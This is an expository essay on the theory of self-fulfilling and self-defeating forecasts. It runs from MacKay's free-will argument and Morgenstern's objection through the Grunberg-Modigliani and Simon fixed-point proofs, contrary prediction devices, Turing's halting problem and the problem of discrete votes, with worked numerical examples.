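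Landsberg and Evans returned to the subject in *Free will in a mechanistic universe? An extension* (1972). That same year, J. McDermott published a paper whose title summed up MacKay's position as "I'm free because I don't yet know what I'm going to do". In 1973, L. W. de Witt argued that the position contradicts itself. MacKay replied in the journal again that year, still defending what he now called the "logical indeterminateness" of human choices.

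Coghill thinks that McDermott and de Witt missed the point. Norman corrects McDermott's title to say that I am free because I have not yet *decided* what to do, which is also why I don't know what I will do. This is closer to MacKay's view, but it does little to answer the stock argument, whose supporters agree that Ann has not yet decided but think that the state of her brain already fixes what she will decide.

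### Hasker's objection

The philosopher William Hasker pressed this point in 1978. He proposed that the observer keep correcting the forecast until further corrections make no practical difference, and include in it the prediction that Ann will believe it. If the calculation is right, causes in her brain will then make her believe it. It is logically possible that she will disbelieve it, but it is also logically possible that she will turn into a toad on reading it, and neither will happen. Hasker concluded that the outcome isn't up to her in any sense that matters.

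MacKay replied that Hasker had confused what Ann is able to believe with what she is rationally obliged to believe. He argued that because the forecast would not be as well founded if she rejected it, she has no obligation to accept it, even if her brain makes it certain that she will.

Hasker answered that on this test no forecast could be binding on a chooser, whatever people were like, so the test can't show that people are free. He seems to be right about complete descriptions of a brain. A complete description of Ann's brain has to include whether she believes that very description, so it can't be true both if she believes it and if she doesn't, and therefore can't be binding on her. The same holds for an addict reaching for a cigarette. Tinker suggests that the result may be a necessary truth and not, as Hasker thought, an empty tautology. This doesn't help, because it would then be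 a necessary truth that the addict is free.

MacKay could avoid the problem by applying the test to forecasts of actions, such as "tea", instead of complete descriptions. The test can then separate free actions from unfree ones. He applied it this way in the article for Christian graduates, where a sneeze at an advanced stage counts as involuntary because an observer can safely predict it to the sneezer. At a discussion in the 1960s, someone compared MacKay's view to the Stoic remark that a falling stone, if it could think, would believe that it fell of its own free will. By this test the stone would be wrong, since it will land whatever it believes. The addict who will light the cigarette whatever he believes also counts as unfree.

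But the test now gives the wrong result for people who know what they want. Coghill says there is no way he would have beans with a full English breakfast. He uses the example only to show that a person can correctly believe a forecast of their own choice, but it also counts against MacKay's test. If Coghill would refuse the beans whether or not he believed the forecast "no beans", the forecast is binding on him, and the test implies that he doesn't refuse them freely. This is especially awkward for MacKay, who thought that a close connection between a choice and the preceding state of the brain makes the chooser more clearly responsible. The closer that connection is, the more likely a forecast is to stay correct after the chooser hears it.

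### Freedom, assent or ignorance

MacKay's definition of freedom, which Coghill quotes from a later book, *The Clockwork Image*, requires more than the absence of a binding forecast. By this definition, a choice is up to Ann if nobody makes it unless she does, if she is in a position to make it, and if no complete specification of the outcome already exists that she would be correct to accept as inevitable and would be unable to falsify. The argument about forecasts supports only the third condition.

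A supporter of the stock argument can accept that condition and still ask whether Ann could have ordered coffee, given the actual state of her brain and no forecast. In his Gifford Lectures, late in his life, MacKay answered that people, not brains, make choices, so whether Ann could have done otherwise is a different question from whether her brain could have. That may be right, but it is a separate argument about two ways of describing a person, and its strength does not depend on the idea of forecasting.

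Coghill also objects to the word "inevitable". If Ann's brain is in a certain state, it may follow necessarily that she orders tea. It doesn't follow that her ordering tea is itself necessary, because her brain could have been in another state. Coghill argues that MacKay confuses these two claims in his version of the argument, but that stating it in terms of possible worlds can repair it.

Helmut Fink, in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, holds that "logical indeterminacy" doesn't exist and that there is only the chooser's ignorance. He expects self-consistent forecasts of a choice to be possible in principle. If so, there are objective truths about what Ann will choose, and she just doesn't know them. Fink thinks this ignorance matters, because Ann can't weigh tea against coffee unless both seem open to her. He suggests that someone who had learned the outcome could put it out of mind and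 resume deliberating, though he admits this would look "a little schizophrenic".

"Ignorance" seems the right word when Ann could learn a forecast without upsetting it, as with "coffee" in the example or "no beans" at breakfast. It is less apt for the secret forecast "tea". People can usually learn a fact they don't know, but Ann can't learn in advance that she will order tea, because she would then order coffee. MacKay therefore found a limit on rational assent, since there are some truths about what a person will do that the person can't accept beforehand without making them false. The stock argument is wrong to treat Ann as someone who merely lacks information. But this limit isn't freedom, because it would apply equally if a hypnotist had planted her whole pattern of responses, ordering tea when she reads nothing and coffee when she reads "tea".

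## Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon: a published forecast can still come true

MacKay accepted that an observer can sometimes find a forecast that Ann would make true by believing it. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, asked under what conditions such a forecast exists for a whole market or electorate.

### Morgenstern's case against economic forecasting

Oskar Morgenstern's *Wirtschaftsprognose* (1928), a book on economic forecasting, contains the classic argument that economists can never publish a forecast that comes true. In the 1920s, new statistical methods had encouraged many economists to try to predict business conditions. The Harvard Economic Service, for example, based its forecasts on three curves, labelled A, B and C. Morgenstern thought the economy was too complex for such curves to reveal a regular pattern. He also had an objection that would apply even to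 a forecaster with perfect data and a perfect theory.

Suppose a respected institute announces that wheat will be expensive after the next harvest. Farmers who trust the institute sow more wheat, and the larger crop brings the price down. If the institute foresees this and announces a lower price, farmers sow less, and the price ends up higher than announced. Each corrected forecast changes how much farmers sow. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Morgenstern concluded that publishing an economic forecast with authority necessarily invalidates it. He thought the same difficulty affected predictions about society in general, but not predictions of natural events.

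He illustrated the regress with Sherlock Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty. Holmes takes the train to Dover. If Moriarty expects him to stay on until Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can foresee that too, in which case Holmes should go on to Dover after all, and so on without end.

The Holmes story is a poor guide to prices because Holmes has only two stations to choose from, so every correction sends him from one to the other. A price can change by as little as a cent, so an intermediate forecast may need no further correction.

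### Bandwagons and underdogs

Election polls raise the same worry. Voters who see a poll may shift towards the leading party (a bandwagon effect) or towards the party that is behind (an underdog effect). In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues trace the bandwagon effect to voters' mental shortcuts and the underdog effect to their sense of fairness. They note that researchers disagree about how strong the two effects are.

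Either effect can make an accurate poll inaccurate. With a strong enough underdog effect, a candidate could lose because a poll correctly reported that the candidate was ahead. According to Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), Simon wrote that he had learned of the general problem from the economist Friedrich Hayek.

### A price that depends on its own forecast

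Grunberg and Modigliani studied the market for a typical commodity. Palacio-Vera describes their model as a system of simultaneous equations in which the market price depends on the price suppliers expect, which depends on the published forecast. Solving the system without a published forecast gives the correct private prediction. When a forecast is published, the system reduces to the response function p = R(P), where P is the forecast price and p is the resulting market price.

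A small wheat market with invented numbers shows how this works. Buyers want 120 − 10p thousand tons at a price of p dollars. Farmers have to decide how much to sow before they know the price, and they grow five thousand tons for every dollar they expect. If they expect a price of e dollars, the crop is 5e, and the price at which buyers take all of it is

p = 12 − 0.5e.

Farmers who hear no forecast expect last year's price of $6, so they grow 30 thousand tons and the price is $9. A forecast of $9 is therefore correct if the forecaster keeps it private. If the forecaster publishes it and farmers believe it completely, the expected price e rises to $9 and the actual price p falls to $7.50. To find a forecast P that stays correct when published, the forecaster sets p and e both equal to P, which gives P = 12 − 0.5P, so P = 8.

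The self-consistent forecast changes if farmers only partly trust the forecaster. Suppose they expect a price halfway between last year's and the published one. A forecast of $8 then leads them to expect $7, and the actual price is $8.50. The self-consistent forecast is now $8.40.

| Published forecast | Farmers' confidence in it | Price they expect | Crop (thousand tons) | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
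| None | – | $6.00 | 30 | $9.00 |
| $9.00 | Full | $9.00 | 45 | $7.50 |
| $8.00 | Full | $8.00 | 40 | $8.00 |
| $8.00 | Half | $7.00 | 35 | $8.50 |
| $8.40 | Half | $7.20 | 36 | $8.40 |

Palacio-Vera makes this point about the original model, in which each assumption about how suppliers form their expectations produces a different correct forecast. To calculate the correct forecast, the forecaster has to know all the equations of the market and how far suppliers will believe the announcement. Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that the forecaster knows both. They required only that R be continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the price jump, and that the price stay between fixed limits. R does not have to be a straight line, although it is one in the wheat market.

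### A vote that follows a poll

Simon's model concerns a candidate's share of the vote after a pollster publishes a forecast of it. The model again has three quantities: the share the candidate would get without a published forecast, the published forecast P, and the actual share R(P). Simon didn't have to assume limits, as Grunberg and Modigliani did for prices, because a vote share always lies between 0 and 1. He still had to assume that R(P) varies continuously with P.

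Suppose that 55 per cent of voters intend to vote for a candidate in a two-way race, and that there is an underdog effect:

R(P) = 0.55 − 0.4(P − 0.5).

A forecast of a tie (P = 0.5) creates no underdog, so it leaves the candidate's share at 55 per cent. The candidate loses four-tenths of a point for every point the forecast is above 50. If the pollster publishes the private figure of 55 per cent, the candidate gets 0.55 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.53, or 53 per cent, and the poll is two points too high.

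Setting R(P) equal to P gives 1.4P = 0.75, so P is about 0.536. In an electorate of 1,000, publishing a forecast of 53.6 per cent reduces the candidate's vote from 550 to about 536, which matches the forecast.

With a bandwagon effect of the same size, the minus sign in front of 0.4 becomes a plus. Publishing 55 per cent then produces 57 per cent, and the self-consistent forecast is about 58.3 per cent. So the correct public forecast may be higher or lower than the private one, and moving every published forecast towards 50 per cent would be the wrong correction for this electorate.

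A stronger underdog effect can change the winner. If the 0.4 becomes 1.2 for forecasts near half, the candidate gets 49 per cent after a published forecast of 55 per cent and loses the election. The candidate still wins if the self-consistent forecast, about 52.3 per cent, is published instead. The self-consistent forecast has the candidate winning under any continuous underdog effect in which a forecast of a dead heat leaves the candidate on 55 per cent. Lower forecasts would leave the candidate with at least that share, so only a forecast above 50 per cent can come true.

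### The proof

These examples have solutions because their response functions are straight lines with convenient slopes. The general proof uses the intermediate value theorem, so it doesn't depend on the shape of R. By that theorem, a continuous function that is positive at one end of an interval and negative at the other is zero somewhere in between.

Let R be a continuous function that takes every forecast between 0 and 1 to an outcome between 0 and 1. Define

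g(P) = R(P) − P,

the amount by which the outcome exceeds the forecast. At P = 0, the outcome can't be lower than the forecast, so g(0) ≥ 0. At P = 1, the outcome can't be higher, so g(1) ≤ 0. If g is zero at either end, that forecast is self-consistent. Otherwise g is positive at 0 and negative at 1, and because R is continuous, g is continuous too. The intermediate value theorem then gives some P\* between 0 and 1 with g(P\*) = 0, which means that R(P\*) = P\*.

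In the underdog example, g falls from 0.75 at 0 to −0.65 at 1 and passes through zero at 0.536. The same proof works for a price that stays between a lower limit a and an upper limit b, with a and b in place of 0 and 1.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present Simon's argument as a drawing exercise. A square has the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, and the two are equal on its diagonal. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil or leaving the square must touch the diagonal.

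The curve can leave the square if the price has no upper limit. Suppose that sellers react to every announced price by holding back just enough stock to push the actual price a dollar above it. Then R(P) = P + 1, which is continuous, but no forecast is correct. The proof needs an upper limit on the price to rule out this case. The most that any buyer can pay is such a limit, because sellers can't push the price above it.

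### Responses that jump

Lifting the pencil corresponds to a jump in how voters respond to the forecast. Suppose that voters ignore the exact figure in a poll and notice only who is ahead. The candidate gets 48 per cent of the vote if the forecast is above 50 per cent, and 52 per cent otherwise. Any forecast above 50 is then too high and any other forecast is too low, so no published forecast can come true. At the halfway mark, g jumps from 0.02 to −0.02 without ever being zero.

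Replacing the jump with a steep slope makes a correct forecast possible again. If the candidate's share falls smoothly from 52 to 48 per cent as the forecast rises from 49.9 to 50.1, a forecast of exactly 50 comes true. But the forecast must be very precise, because a pollster who publishes 50.1 instead is wrong by more than two points.

Upward jumps in R don't rule out a self-consistent forecast. If the example is reversed, so that the candidate gets 52 per cent when the forecast is above half and 48 per cent otherwise, both 52 and 48 are self-consistent. Nachbar (2022), in *Fixed Point Theorems*, explains that this is a case of a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski. If a higher forecast never produces a lower outcome, and both stay between 0 and 1, a self-consistent forecast exists however often R jumps, because g can get from positive to negative without being zero only by jumping down.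 A pure bandwagon effect therefore can't make a correct public forecast impossible, although it may allow several.

Continuity is more plausible for electorates than for individual voters. If one voter switches when the forecast reaches 52 per cent, another at 53 and another at 57, the total changes gradually as the forecast rises. In the example with the jump, everyone who switches does so at exactly the same point. (Even a gradual total moves by whole votes, which critics of Simon's proof have held against it.)

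### Forecasting several quantities at once

With three candidates, a forecast has three shares that add up to 100 per cent. Correcting one share changes the others, and voters may respond to the whole set. A pollster can't work through the candidates one at a time, finding a share for each that will still be correct once published, because each new figure may make the earlier ones wrong.

Every possible forecast and every possible outcome is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for a unanimous vote for one candidate. The pencil argument no longer works, because it relied on the diagonal cutting the square in two, so that a line from one edge to the other had to cross it. The forecast and the outcome each consist of three shares, but any two shares determine the third, so the graph of R is a surface in four dimensions. Nachbar points out that the surface replacing the diagonal doesn't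 divide that space, just as a straight line doesn't divide a room. The pencil argument therefore doesn't rule out a graph that goes around this surface without touching it.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem rules this out. It states that every continuous function from a compact, convex set in n-dimensional space to itself has a fixed point. A compact set is bounded and includes its own edge, and a convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points. A flat ring is not convex because of its hole, and turning it halfway round is a continuous function with no fixed point. The triangle of forecasts is both compact and convex.

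Nachbar gives a proof that is easy to restate in terms of polling. It divides the triangle into a fine grid of smaller triangles and treats each corner in the grid as a possible forecast. If any of these forecasts is self-consistent, the proof is finished. If not, each one overrates at least one candidate, because the forecast shares and the actual shares have the same total. The proof then labels each corner with a candidate whom that forecast overrates. A forecast can't overrate a candidate if it gives them a share of zero, so a candidate's label never appears on the edge of the large triangle where that candidate's share is zero.

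By Sperner's lemma, at least one small triangle has three different names at its corners. These corners are three very similar forecasts, one of which overrates the first candidate, one the second and one the third. Finer grids give smaller triangles of this kind, and some sequence of them shrinks to a single forecast. By continuity, no candidate can receive more than that forecast gives them. Since the forecast shares and the actual shares both add up to 100 per cent, no candidate can receive less either, so the forecast is self-consistent.

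The same theorem applies when an economist forecasts many prices together, as long as each price stays within fixed limits and responds continuously to the whole set of forecasts. Both 1954 papers used it, although the intermediate value theorem would have been enough for one price or one vote share.

### Private prediction as the harder task

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that a self-consistent forecast exists whenever the outcome stays within limits and responds continuously to the forecast. If chance also affects the outcome, R(P) can stand for the average outcome that follows forecast P, and the self-consistent forecast is then correct on average. As Perdomo observes, the proofs don't provide a practical method for finding this forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a general model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct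 public prediction may not exist unless it is based on very narrow data.

This is still enough to refute Morgenstern's claim that publication necessarily invalidates a forecast. His regress shows that a forecaster who ignores the effect of publication will usually be wrong, and that correcting for it once may not be enough, but it doesn't show that every possible forecast is wrong. In the wheat market, farmers react to a forecast of $8 as they do to any other, by changing how much they sow, and this brings the price to $8.

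Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction already arise in private prediction, where the forecast is not published. Economists often lack the data and theory to predict a price even privately. If they could do so, on this view, publishing the prediction would add no further obstacle in principle.

The conclusion is correct only if private prediction includes predicting what would happen after each possible announcement, even those nobody will ever make. A forecaster who knows only that wheat will cost $9 if nobody publishes a forecast has a perfect private prediction but can't work out the figure of $8. Grunberg and Modigliani can fairly count the conditional predictions as part of the private task, since they can all remain private. But past prices may offer little evidence about them, particularly if nobody has published a forecast in that market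 before.

### From public predictions to rational expectations

The economist John Muth took up the idea in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (1961). He proposed that firms' expectations are, on average, the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory, and he called such expectations "rational". He too used a market in which producers must decide on their output before they know the price. Without random shocks such as the weather, his hypothesis requires the expected price e to equal the actual price p. In the wheat market this gives e = 12 − 0.5e, so e = 8. This is the same equation as for a fully believed forecast, but in Muth's version no forecaster has to publish the answer, because the farmers already expect it.

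He reasoned that a gap between the theory's prediction and the firms' expectations would create an opportunity for profit. Someone who knew that wheat would sell for $9 while other farmers expected $6 could grow more of it, or sell them a better forecast. Such opportunities disappear only when the firms' average expectation matches the theory's prediction. Muth therefore inferred that a public prediction in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense would have no substantial effect on the economy unless it drew on inside information.

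Muth meant this as a description of how firms behave, not a claim that every firm predicts perfectly or that they all agree. Unlike the 1954 theorem, it could turn out to be false. As evidence, he cited surveys in which the average expectation in an industry was as accurate as elaborate systems of equations. He thanked Modigliani, among others, for comments. In the paper, he disagreed with Simon's argument that economic theories assume too much rationality. Muth thought that theories of changing prices did not assume enough.

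## Why a machine built to contradict its forecast defeats every predictor

The 1954 proofs are about quantities that can change gradually, such as a price or a share of the vote. When only two outcomes are possible, a simple electrical device can make a correct public forecast impossible. Philosophers call this the "paradox of predictability" and have disagreed since the 1960s about whether the predictor fails because it lacks information, because it runs out of time, or because no answer it could give would be correct.

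### A light that does the opposite

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that flashes a red light if given the prediction "green" and a green light if given the prediction "red". This is a contrary device ("counterpredictive" or "contrapredictive" in the literature). A pair of crossed wires is enough to make it work, without free will or exotic physics. In a version that Takács describes, a superintelligent predictor has to press one of two coloured buttons at 11:59 to predict which light will come on at noon. The predictor knows every law of nature, how the box works, and that the box's designer wanted the prediction to fail.

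Rummens and Cuypers reduce the problem to a few equations. Let P be the prediction and A the light that comes on, with 0 for red and 1 for green. The predictor's task is to make P = A. But the predictor reveals P to the box, and the wiring then makes A = not-P. Putting the two together gives

P = not-P,

which has no solution. With these numbers, not-P is 1 − P, so the equation would hold if P were ½, but there is no button for ½.

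The laws and the initial state still fix which light comes on. Rummens and Cuypers suppose that a predictor presses red by default when it finds no solution. The light will then be green, and anyone who knows about the default can work this out, including the predictor. It could correctly write "green" on a slip of paper at 11:58 and seal it in an envelope, but pressing the green button would make its prediction wrong.

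An external predictor avoids this difficulty because its prediction, P\*, is a third unknown. The initial state fixes both P and A, and the external predictor can set P\* equal to A. The embedded predictor has to satisfy P = A as well as the two equations that already fix P and A, so it has three equations for two unknowns. No one could build a box to contradict the external predictor, because P\* always equals A and the box would have to do the opposite of what it does.

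Rummens and Cuypers conclude that the paradox arises because an embedded predictor's predictions are physical events. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, objects that this doesn't explain why a perfect predictor and a contrary device can't coexist. The objection is fair. If the device is wired to copy the prediction, the prediction is still a physical event, yet it always comes true, so a complete explanation also has to mention the wiring.

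### When the device works out the prediction itself

A prediction sealed in an envelope can be correct because the machine can't read it and contradict it. In 1965, Scriven ruled this out by supposing that the person or computer being predicted has the same information as the predictor and can repeat the calculation. If that information correctly implied that the person would turn left, the person would work this out and turn right. So the predictor can't infer a correct prediction from that information, even one it keeps secret.

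Scriven proposed an experiment to test whether anyone could defy a forecast based on complete knowledge. Someone guesses whether Scriven will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven does the opposite. Each guess has a one-in-two chance of matching an omniscient psychologist's prediction. After ten rounds, Scriven has defied all ten guesses, and the chance that none of them matched the psychologist's prediction is only 1 in 1,024, so he has almost certainly defied at least one prediction the psychologist would have made.

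Scriven thought he had proved that the information implies no correct prediction. Rummens and Cuypers reply that he confused what the information implies with what anyone can deduce from it. In a deterministic universe, a complete description of the initial state and the laws does imply which way the person will turn. But deducing it is a physical process, and if the person makes the same deduction, they can react to the result.

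### Who finishes calculating first

Scriven's version also assumes that both sides can finish their calculations. Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, call this the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it. The predictor and the person being predicted, whom they call the avoider, each have to work out what the other will calculate, so the more one calculates, the more the other has to.

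Suppose the predictor and the avoider each need twice as many steps as the other has. A predictor with 2,000 steps can finish against an avoider with 1,000, and its prediction is correct because the avoider never learns what it is. An avoider with 4,000 steps would defeat the same predictor. But no pair of numbers allows both to finish, because they can't each have twice as many steps as the other.

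Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there could be an avoider who defeats it, but they deny that this gives Scriven the single avoider he wanted, one who defeats every predictor. Scriven could suppose that the avoider can calculate without limit and wait to choose until it has finished. But the predictor could then be unlimited too, and both would calculate forever unless the Compatibility Premise is true after all.

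The box with two lights avoids this objection because it has almost nothing to calculate. It reads the button at 11:59 and has a minute to switch on the other light. The same box defeats a predictor of any speed. Lewis and Richardson say that an avoider who hears the prediction in time will act against it, so their objection works against Scriven's version but not this one.

Rummens and Cuypers use the fixed deadline to answer others who explained the paradox by speed of computation, including the statistician I. J. Good in 1971. Without a deadline, a very fast predictor could wait until the box no longer had time to respond and then announce the right colour. But by then the event would be practically under way, so the announcement would hardly be a prediction.

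### Missing knowledge

The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested in 1968 that the predictor fails because it lacks some knowledge. Rummens and Cuypers answer that more knowledge about the box, or about how the predictor affects it, does not change the equation P = not-P. For example, the predictor that presses red by default can know everything relevant and still press the wrong button.

Ismael gives a more elaborate explanation based on information. In Newtonian physics, only a complete list of past events determines a later one, because some further object could always interfere. But a predictor inside the world can collect facts forever without learning that it has them all.

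Special relativity makes the limit stricter, because no signal travels faster than light. At 11:59 a burst of radiation thirty light-seconds away could be heading for the box. It would arrive half a minute before noon, but the predictor could not yet have received any sign of it. Ismael concludes that determinism does not guarantee that a perfect predictor can exist inside the world.

This is a good reason to doubt that an embedded predictor could foresee everything, but it doesn't explain why the box defeats the predictor. Shielding the box from radiation would not make the green button correct. Ismael accepts a second part to the explanation, which she calls interference. Any calculation of the colour from the earlier facts must include the prediction as a step, and the box is designed so that making the prediction causes it to be wrong.

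She also compares the paradox to the time traveller who sets out to kill his own grandfather and would have to be stopped by something, such as slipping on a banana peel. A predictor with complete information facing a contrary device seems to need a similar accident, but only if the button it presses must always show what it believes. Otherwise it can know that the light will be green, press red, and so give a wrong prediction without any accident. A device that could read the predictor's beliefs directly would put the predictor in the position of MacKay's Ann, who can't believe "tea" without making it false.

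### Turing's halting problem

Another explanation relies on Turing's 1936 proof that no program can work out, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. The proof takes only a few steps:

1. Suppose there is such a program, H. Given any program p and input x, it correctly answers "stops" or "runs forever".
2. Use H to build a program D. Given a program p, D asks H what p will do with its own code as input. If H answers "stops", D runs forever. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.
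3. Give D its own code. If H answers that D will stop, D runs forever, and if H answers that it will run forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so no such program exists.

Weber and Cano-Jorge's *A note on the logic of Turing's halting paradox* treats this as the same type of paradox as the Liar ("This sentence is false"). *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes the problem of predicting someone who rebels against predictions as having a similar structure.

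In a 2023 paper, the philosopher Victor Gijsbers derives the paradox directly from Turing's proof, according to Takács. D resembles Scriven's avoider because it can run H itself, so nobody has to tell it the prediction. Gijsbers therefore thinks it doesn't matter whether anyone reveals the prediction or whether the predictor is inside the world. A predictor outside the world should also fail if it follows an algorithm that the device can run.

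Syrakos (2023) argues in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* that the halting problem concerns what a program will *ever* do, whereas the contrary device acts at a known time. This is much the same as the reply to Popper's Gödelian question.

Syrakos is right about the halting problem itself, but a version of Turing's argument works with a deadline. Suppose a program F needs at most 1,000 steps to predict whether any program will print 0 or 1 at step 2,000. Someone could write a program that runs F on its own code, waits, and prints the opposite of F's prediction at step 2,000, so F is wrong about this program. A slower predictor that runs the program for 2,000 steps will be right.

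With a deadline, the argument shows only that no forecaster can be right about every program that has time to run the forecaster first. This is close to what Lewis and Richardson had already granted, that each predictor has some avoider who can defeat it. It also limits Gijsbers's claim about outsiders, because an outsider with more time than the device has can finish the calculation and get the right answer, even if the device knows the same algorithm.

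### An impossible instruction

Syrakos argues that the predictor fails because it has to follow an instruction that nobody could follow. In one of his examples, someone shows you an empty square on a sheet of paper and asks you to indicate whether it will be empty or filled in a few seconds' time. To answer "empty" you have to fill it in, and to answer "filled" you have to leave it empty. Without the word "prediction", the instruction is to fill the square and have it empty, or leave it empty and have it filled. The impossibility of doing either is no reason to conclude that squares are unpredictable.

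He also considers a computer that keeps correcting its answer. It switches between red and green forever, like Holmes between his two stations, because neither answer is correct.

This explanation of the box seems right. The wires contradict the predictor only because of a convention about what each button means, and swapping the labels would make the device copy the forecast instead. But the convention matters more when a forecast is about people. Syrakos acknowledges that a person who wants to defy a forecast responds to its meaning, so changing the language doesn't help if the person understands both languages.

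Takács instead attributes the predictor's failure to the impossibility of self-prediction, because she thinks a predictor that affects the box must also predict itself. She criticises Rummens and Cuypers for not considering the case in which a predictor predicts itself. But the default prediction that Rummens and Cuypers describe is a counterexample. A predictor that knows it will press red has correctly predicted its own action and knows that the light will be green, but it still has no correct button to press.

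### Four possible responses

An outcome with two possible values can depend on a forecast in only four ways, and the contrary device is one of them. Each is a response function, as in the bridge example.

| How the box responds | Light after "red" | Light after "green" | Self-consistent forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always red | Red | Red | One: "red" |
| Always green | Green | Green | One: "green" |
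| Copies the forecast | Red | Green | Two: "red" and "green" |
| Contradicts the forecast | Green | Red | None |

Rummens and Cuypers call the copying device "fatalist" and treat it as an exception. They hold that there is generally no solution when an outcome depends on its own prediction. The table doesn't support this, because three of its four responses allow a correct forecast.

Adding more outcomes doesn't make contradiction the usual case either. With n possible outcomes, (n − 1)ⁿ of the nⁿ response functions have no self-consistent forecast. That is 25 per cent for two outcomes and about 30 per cent for three, and the share never goes above 37 per cent. This count gives no reason to think that self-consistent forecasts are rare, though it doesn't show which responses are common in practice.

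Rummens and Cuypers are more convincing on Goldman's "book of life". Goldman suggested that in some deterministic universes, a person could read a complete and correct account of their own life without making it false. Every prediction in the book would have to remain true once the person had read it. If the reader responded separately to ten two-way predictions, with the four responses equally likely each time, the chance of never giving the contrary response would be about 6 per cent, and a book covering a whole life would contain far more than ten predictions.

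### From two lights to a dial

The theorem of Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon doesn't apply to the box because there is nothing between red and green. Suppose the lights are replaced with a dial whose pointer can stop anywhere from 0 to 100, and the pointer moves to 100 − P after a forecast of P. A forecast of 0 sends it to 100 and a forecast of 100 sends it to 0, as in the contrary device, but a forecast of 50 sends it to 50. On a scale from 0 to 1, that forecast is 1/2, which solves the equation P = 1 − P that had no solution for the two buttons.

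By the 1954 theorem, the designer of a dial can defeat every forecast only by making the pointer's response jump.

Scriven used this kind of jump against Simon. He thought it very plausible that voters respond suddenly at 50 per cent, because the forecast winner changes there. Suppose a candidate would get 55 per cent of the vote, but some supporters desert if a forecast shows the candidate winning. If the deserters make up 3 per cent of the electorate, a forecast of 52 per cent comes true. If they make up 8 per cent, the candidate gets 47 per cent after any forecast of victory and 55 per cent after any other forecast, so no forecast can be correct.

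Scriven also argued that Simon's pollster succeeds only by knowing two things that the voters don't: how they would vote without a forecast, and how they respond to one. A single rich voter who found out both could spoil the forecast by buying votes, but that voter's response would have to jump too. If the number of votes bought changed gradually with the forecast, the vote total would still respond continuously, and some forecast would be correct.

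### Forecasting a probability

A forecaster might try to avoid choosing between red and green by announcing a probability p that the light will be green. Whether this helps depends on how the box responds to p.

Suppose that the box contains a random number generator, and that after hearing p it turns green with probability

R(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p.

The more confidently someone forecasts green, the less likely green becomes. But R(p), the chance of green when the forecast is p, is continuous, so at least one forecast matches the chance it produces. Setting R(p) = p gives 1.5p = 0.9, so p = 0.6. If the forecaster announces 60 per cent every day, the light will be green on about 60 per cent of days.

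Scriven thought that contrary people could falsify statistical forecasts as easily as any others. If a forecaster concludes that someone will choose from the first half of a list r per cent of the time, he wrote, the person can do so 100 − r per cent of the time instead. This rule fails when r is 50, because the person then does what the forecaster expects. To defeat every statistical forecast, the person's behaviour must change suddenly at some value of r, as with the dial.

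A machine can defeat a forecaster even when the forecast can be any probability from 0 to 1. Suppose the forecaster gives a probability p that a box will turn green, and the box is built to turn red if p is above ½ and green otherwise. If p is above ½, the box is certain to turn red, so the correct probability was 0. If p is ½ or less, the box is certain to turn green, so the correct probability was 1. No value of p is correct.

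Small random errors in the box can make a correct forecast possible again. Suppose the box misreads p by a random amount, with all errors up to 0.01 in either direction equally likely. Its chance of turning green then falls steadily from 1 to 0 as p rises from 0.49 to 0.51, so a forecast of ½ is correct. This works only if the forecaster does not know the errors. If the forecaster could foresee each misreading, they would know which colour every announcement would produce, and again no announcement would be correct.

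## Whether the existence of a self-consistent forecast is enough

Simon's theorem applies only if the vote responds smoothly to the forecast. In 1982 the Norwegian mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that votes can't do this, so Simon had proved nothing about elections. Even if the theorem does apply to elections, a pollster may be unable to find a self-consistent forecast, or may find several and have to choose.

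### Votes are whole numbers

A candidate can get 535 votes or 536, but nothing in between. Aubert argued that Simon therefore could not treat the vote as a continuous quantity or use Brouwer's theorem. The cosmologist John Barrow made a similar objection in his book *Impossibility*, which the economist Steven Durlauf criticised in his review "Taking it to the limits" (*Times Higher Education*, 1998). Barrow replied in a letter, insisting that the theorem doesn't work for discrete systems such as choices.

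This is mathematically correct, but the resulting error may be tiny. In the underdog effect from Simon's model, a candidate loses 0.4 points for every point the forecast is above 50. In an electorate of 1,000, a forecast of f votes gives the candidate 750 − 0.4f votes, rounded down. A forecast of 535 produces 536 votes, and a forecast of 536 produces 535. No whole-number forecast is correct, as Aubert feared, but either of these misses by only one vote.

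The table compares this gentle response with the earlier jump, where the candidate gets 48 per cent after a forecast above 50 per cent and 52 per cent after any other forecast.

| Response | Voters | Best forecast (votes) | Result (votes) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 1,000 | 536 | 535 | 1 vote (0.1 points) |
| Gentle | 10 million | 5,357,143 | 5,357,142 | 1 vote (0.00001 points) |
| Jump | 1,000 | 500 | 520 | 20 votes (2 points) |
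| Jump | 10 million | 5,000,000 | 5,200,000 | 200,000 votes (2 points) |

A whole-number version of Simon's proof explains the first two rows. A forecast of no votes can't be too high, and a forecast of every vote can't be too low. As the forecast rises from one to the other, a vote at a time, the gap (the result minus the forecast) therefore goes from at least zero to at most zero. If each step changes the result by at most one vote, the gap changes by at most two, so some forecast near the crossing point is within one vote of the result. With a pure bandwagon effect, a higher forecast never lowers the result, so the gap can shrink by at most one vote per step. It can't become negative without first being exactly zero, so some whole-number forecast is exactly right.

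Chance causes much larger errors than rounding does. If each of 1,000 voters independently has a 53.6 per cent chance of choosing the candidate, the total has a standard deviation of about 16 votes.

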